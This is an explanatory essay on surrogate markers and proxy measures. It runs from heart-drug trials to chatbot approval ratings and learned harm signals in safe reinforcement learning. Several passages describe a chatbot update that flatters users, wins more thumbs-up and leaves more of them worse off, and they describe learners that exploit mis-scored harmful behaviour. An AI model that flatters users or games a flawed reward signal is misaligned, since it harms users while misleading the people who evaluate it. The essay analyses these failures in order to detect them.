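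A proxy can therefore be valid for one action and misleading for another. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, thumbs-up ratings might be a fair way to compare two versions of a chatbot that differ only in how clearly they explain tax rules, but they are a poor way to compare versions that differ in how much they flatter users.

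Even a sensible proxy can be hard to define. Prentice considered judging breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers it left out were almost never fatal, but also narrow enough that, among women with advanced cancer, screening made no difference to the risk of dying.

### More approval and more harm

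Suppose 1,000 people ask an old chatbot model for advice about a personal decision, and 1,000 similar people ask a new model that flatters more. A month later, researchers find out whether the advice left each person better or worse off.

| Result | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, better off | 560 | 540 |
| Thumbs-up, worse off | 90 | 280 |
| No thumbs-up, better off | 140 | 60 |
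| No thumbs-up, worse off | 210 | 120 |

The new model raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 65% to 82%, but the share of people who are better off falls from 70% to 60%, and the number who are worse off rises from 300 to 400. With the old model, 86% of the people who gave a thumbs-up were better off, compared with 40% of the others, so an analyst with only those records would reasonably conclude that approval is a good sign. If those two percentages had stayed the same under the new model, the share of people who were better off would have risen to about 78%.

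Under the new model, 66% of users who gave a thumbs-up were better off, compared with 33% of the others, so approval is still correlated with benefit. But a correlation within each group does not make approval a reliable way to judge the update. Prentice's condition fails because a thumbs-up for the new model is weaker evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up for the old one.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together guarantee that a proxy points in the right direction:

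- People with higher values of the proxy are more likely to do well, with or without the action.
- The action makes high values of the proxy at least as common as before, whatever cut-off we choose.
- Among people with the same value of the proxy, those who received the action do better than those who didn't.

The new chatbot meets all of these conditions except the last. An early trial can't check that one, because doing so requires the late outcomes of people who used the new model.

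A favourable average can also hide harm to a minority. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites research on this "individual surrogate paradox", including limits on the share of people whose good results on the proxy could hide harm. A chatbot update might help most users but worsen the condition of a few who are already unwell.

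### Heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

The classic failure of a proxy in medicine involved patients who had survived a heart attack. Many had extra heartbeats that started in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had a plausible explanation for the link. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, an extra beat comes before the chamber has filled, so it pumps too little blood, and such beats can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Drugs that suppressed these beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

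The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this assumption. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), by March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first phase, in which doctors looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. They found one for 1,727 patients (75%). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients, all of whom had already shown a good result on the proxy, to an active drug or a placebo.

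The investigators stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger either.

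Comparison with the placebo group revealed the harm. Doctors expect some deaths among people who have had heart attacks, so a doctor who saw a patient die on one of these drugs could easily have blamed the disease. OpenAI's A/B testing also had a comparison group, but it measured users' approval and use of the chatbot. To detect slow harm the way the drug trial did, a company would have to keep some users on the old model for months and compare how the two groups fared.

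*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for applying the trial's result to heart conditions that the trial did not cover. A drug that is dangerous soon after a heart attack may be acceptable for other patients, so evidence against a proxy in one group doesn't establish how useful the proxy is in another.

### When a hidden factor misleads

A proxy can mislead even when the action affects the outcome only through that proxy, which is how Prentice's condition is often summarised. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example in which a heart drug works only by suppressing extra beats, and suppression never harms anyone, yet the drug increases deaths.

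The patients are of two types that doctors can't tell apart.

| | Type A (30% of patients) | Type B (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with extra beats | 0% | 98% |
| Chance of survival with beats suppressed | 98% | 99% |
| Chance that beats are suppressed, no drug | 98% | 2% |
| Chance that beats are suppressed, with drug | 79% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed beats from 31% to 93%, but nearly all of that gain is in type B patients, who hardly benefit from suppression. Type A patients' survival depends on suppression, and the drug makes it less likely for them. Overall survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%.

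This example also violates Prentice's condition. Among patients who still have extra beats, about 97% survive without the drug but only about 10% survive with it, because the drug leaves mostly type A patients in that group. Investigators who recorded only heartbeats would have considered the drug a great success. They would have noticed the harm at once if they had also recorded survival.

Yin, Liu and colleagues show that a large enough average benefit from the proxy can rule out such a reversal, though knowing only that the proxy is beneficial on average is not enough. They calculate how large the benefit must be from data on untreated patients and early results from treated ones. Their formula assumes that the action works entirely through the proxy, which would be hard to defend for a chatbot's effect on its users.

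### Combining several early measurements

One early measurement rarely captures everything an action does, so researchers may combine several. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use older records to predict the late outcome from several early measurements. They then calculate this prediction, the surrogate index, for everyone in a new experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups' averages.

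For example, suppose a smaller class raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If older records link each maths point to a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of pupils who finish school, and each reading point to a rise of 1 percentage point, the index predicts that this share will rise by 4 percentage points.

The method relies on three assumptions. First, the treated and untreated groups must be comparable after the researchers account for known differences, which random assignment can ensure. Second, the early measurements together must meet Prentice's condition. Third, these measurements must predict the late outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older records.

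Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, where they had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and built the index from records at three other sites. Using employment, earnings and welfare data from the first six quarters, the index produced estimates close to the programme's measured long-term effects. For average employment, the method also reduced the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, by 35%.

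A surrogate index also worked well on business data in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020). Once the first month had passed, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months was not detectably better than the company's existing practice. How the early data were weighted therefore mattered, as well as the data themselves.

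These were favourable cases, because early employment resembles later employment and early revenue is part of later revenue. Approval of an answer is much less like a user's mental health a year later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that unmeasured factors can make an index overestimate long-term benefits, and that a change to an online product might increase engagement at first but drive users away later. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a method that handles some cases with unmeasured factors under further assumptions.

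Athey and colleagues point out that an experiment without late outcomes can't test Prentice's condition. They recommend building a library of indexes that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. A chatbot company could do this by following users of past updates for months and checking which early measurements predicted harm. The resulting index would be most credible for new updates that resemble the old ones.

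### Learning a harm signal from people's judgements

Designers can ask people whether an action is harmful, rather than whether they like it, and train a model to predict the answers. They can then use this learned harm signal to assess far more behaviour than people could. It is still a proxy signal, because it predicts people's judgements and people can overlook harm.

Chirra and colleagues, whose evaluator marks a whole stretch of behaviour as unsafe if any step in it is harmful, estimate the chance that a given step is safe as

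g / (g + b)

where g is the number of times the step has appeared in safe stretches and b is the number of times it has appeared in unsafe ones. If the estimate is below one-half, their program counts the step as harmful. A harmless step that has appeared 20 times in safe stretches and 30 times in unsafe ones gets an estimate of 40%, so the program wrongly treats it as harmful.

If the labels are correct, a harmful step never appears in a safe stretch, so its estimate is zero. The program can then err only by treating safe steps as harmful, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the learned limit also meets the true one, provided the feedback covers every possible step. But if an evaluator overlooks a certain harm in more than half of the stretches that contain it, the program may learn to treat that harm as safe. Evaluators who like flattery could overlook sycophancy in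 this way.

In 7 of 11 simulated robot tasks, the method earned at least about 80% of the reward of an algorithm that knew the true costs. A harm signal learned with a simple robot also worked, without any new feedback, for one that was harder to control.

The method's caution can greatly reduce the agent's reward when the stretches are long. On a navigation task where the evaluator judged every step, the agent earned 94% as much reward as the algorithm with the true costs. When Li and colleagues tried the method on a similar task with a stricter limit, the agent earned only 25% as much. They attribute the lower reward to feedback on longer stretches.

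Li and colleagues developed an alternative that learns from comparisons. People look at two runs and say which is safer, and also label each run as safe or unsafe. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns these answers into a cost Ĉ for each run, with

P(run 1 is judged safer) = 1 / (1 + e^(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

Li and colleagues counter this model's tendency to underestimate the worst runs by requiring unsafe runs to score above the limit by a margin δ, which they call a dead zone. Suppose the limit is 0 and an unsafe run has a learned cost of 1. The standard method gives it a 73% chance of being unsafe, so training raises its cost only gently. With δ = 1, that chance falls to 50%, and training pushes the cost up nearly twice as strongly.

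The table compares the two methods on three simulated tasks. Accuracy is how well the learned signal predicts the labels, and harm is the average true cost per run after training.

| Task | Harm limit | Standard model: accuracy | Standard model: harm | With dead zone: accuracy | With dead zone: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 85% | 27.0 | 87% | 18.5 |
| Push an object | 35 | 84% | 41.9 | 86% | 34.9 |
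| Press a button | 40 | 82% | 50.8 | 80% | 37.5 |

With the standard model, true harm exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, even though the learned cost was close to its own limit in every task. In the button task, the standard model was slightly more accurate than the safer alternative. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but whether average harm stays within a limit depends heavily on how bad the worst runs are.

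The margin, δ, needs careful tuning. In the goal task, a δ of 0.1 left harm at 27.5, and a δ of 2 reduced it to 16.5 but lowered the reward. Li and colleagues adjust δ during training by comparing the share of runs that the model classifies as unsafe with the share that evaluators label unsafe.

There is less evidence from real people. In the robot and driving tasks, a program with access to the true costs supplied the labels, and an agent trained on those costs produced the recorded runs. A designer would not have the true costs in practice. When Li and colleagues made 30% of the comparison labels wrong in the goal task, their learned costs were slightly further from the true costs than the standard model's.

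They also trained a small language model on real people's judgements. A second language model judged the trained model's answers more harmless than the original model's in 82.1% of comparisons, against 76.5% for a model trained with the standard method. Because the people judged written answers, the test provides no evidence about harm that builds up over months of use.

### How optimisation finds the errors

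A learned signal may work well as long as nobody trains a system to score highly on it. Suppose it scores 999 of every 1,000 kinds of behaviour correctly but gives the remaining one, which is harmful, an excellent score. A designer who checks 100 kinds at random has a 90% chance of finding no mistake, but a learner that compares 5,000 kinds has more than a 99% chance of encountering at least one harmful kind that is scored wrongly. The learner will choose that behaviour if its mistaken score is the highest.

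A limit on harm creates a similar pressure. The learner can usually earn more reward by taking more risk, so it tends to take risks until its harm, as estimated by the learned signal, reaches the limit. If the signal underestimates harm by 7 units, the learner may exceed the true limit by 7 units, as happened in the goal task. A cautious policy that stayed far below the limit would never have revealed the error.

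The learner's behaviour also changes as it improves, so a signal trained on old behaviour may become less reliable. Li and colleagues tested a version that learned its harm signal only from recorded runs. In the goal task, its harm reached 22.7, above the limit of 20. The full method, which also collected new labels during training, reduced it to 18.5.

Chirra and colleagues suggest that new labels correct underestimates of harm more readily than overestimates. The learner avoids an action if the signal overestimates its harm, and so never collects the feedback that would correct the error, whereas it takes an action if the signal underestimates its harm, and evaluators can then correct the mistake. This is useful in a simulator, but with real users the correction comes only after someone has been exposed to the harm. Rating imagined behaviour, as in the arena with the apples, can avoid that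 exposure if the simulator is good enough.

Correction also requires new judgements that are better than the old ones. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, collecting more of their ratings will only strengthen the signal in its favour. In April 2025, the useful warnings came from expert testers who felt something was wrong and from users who complained about the model's behaviour, not from the approval data.
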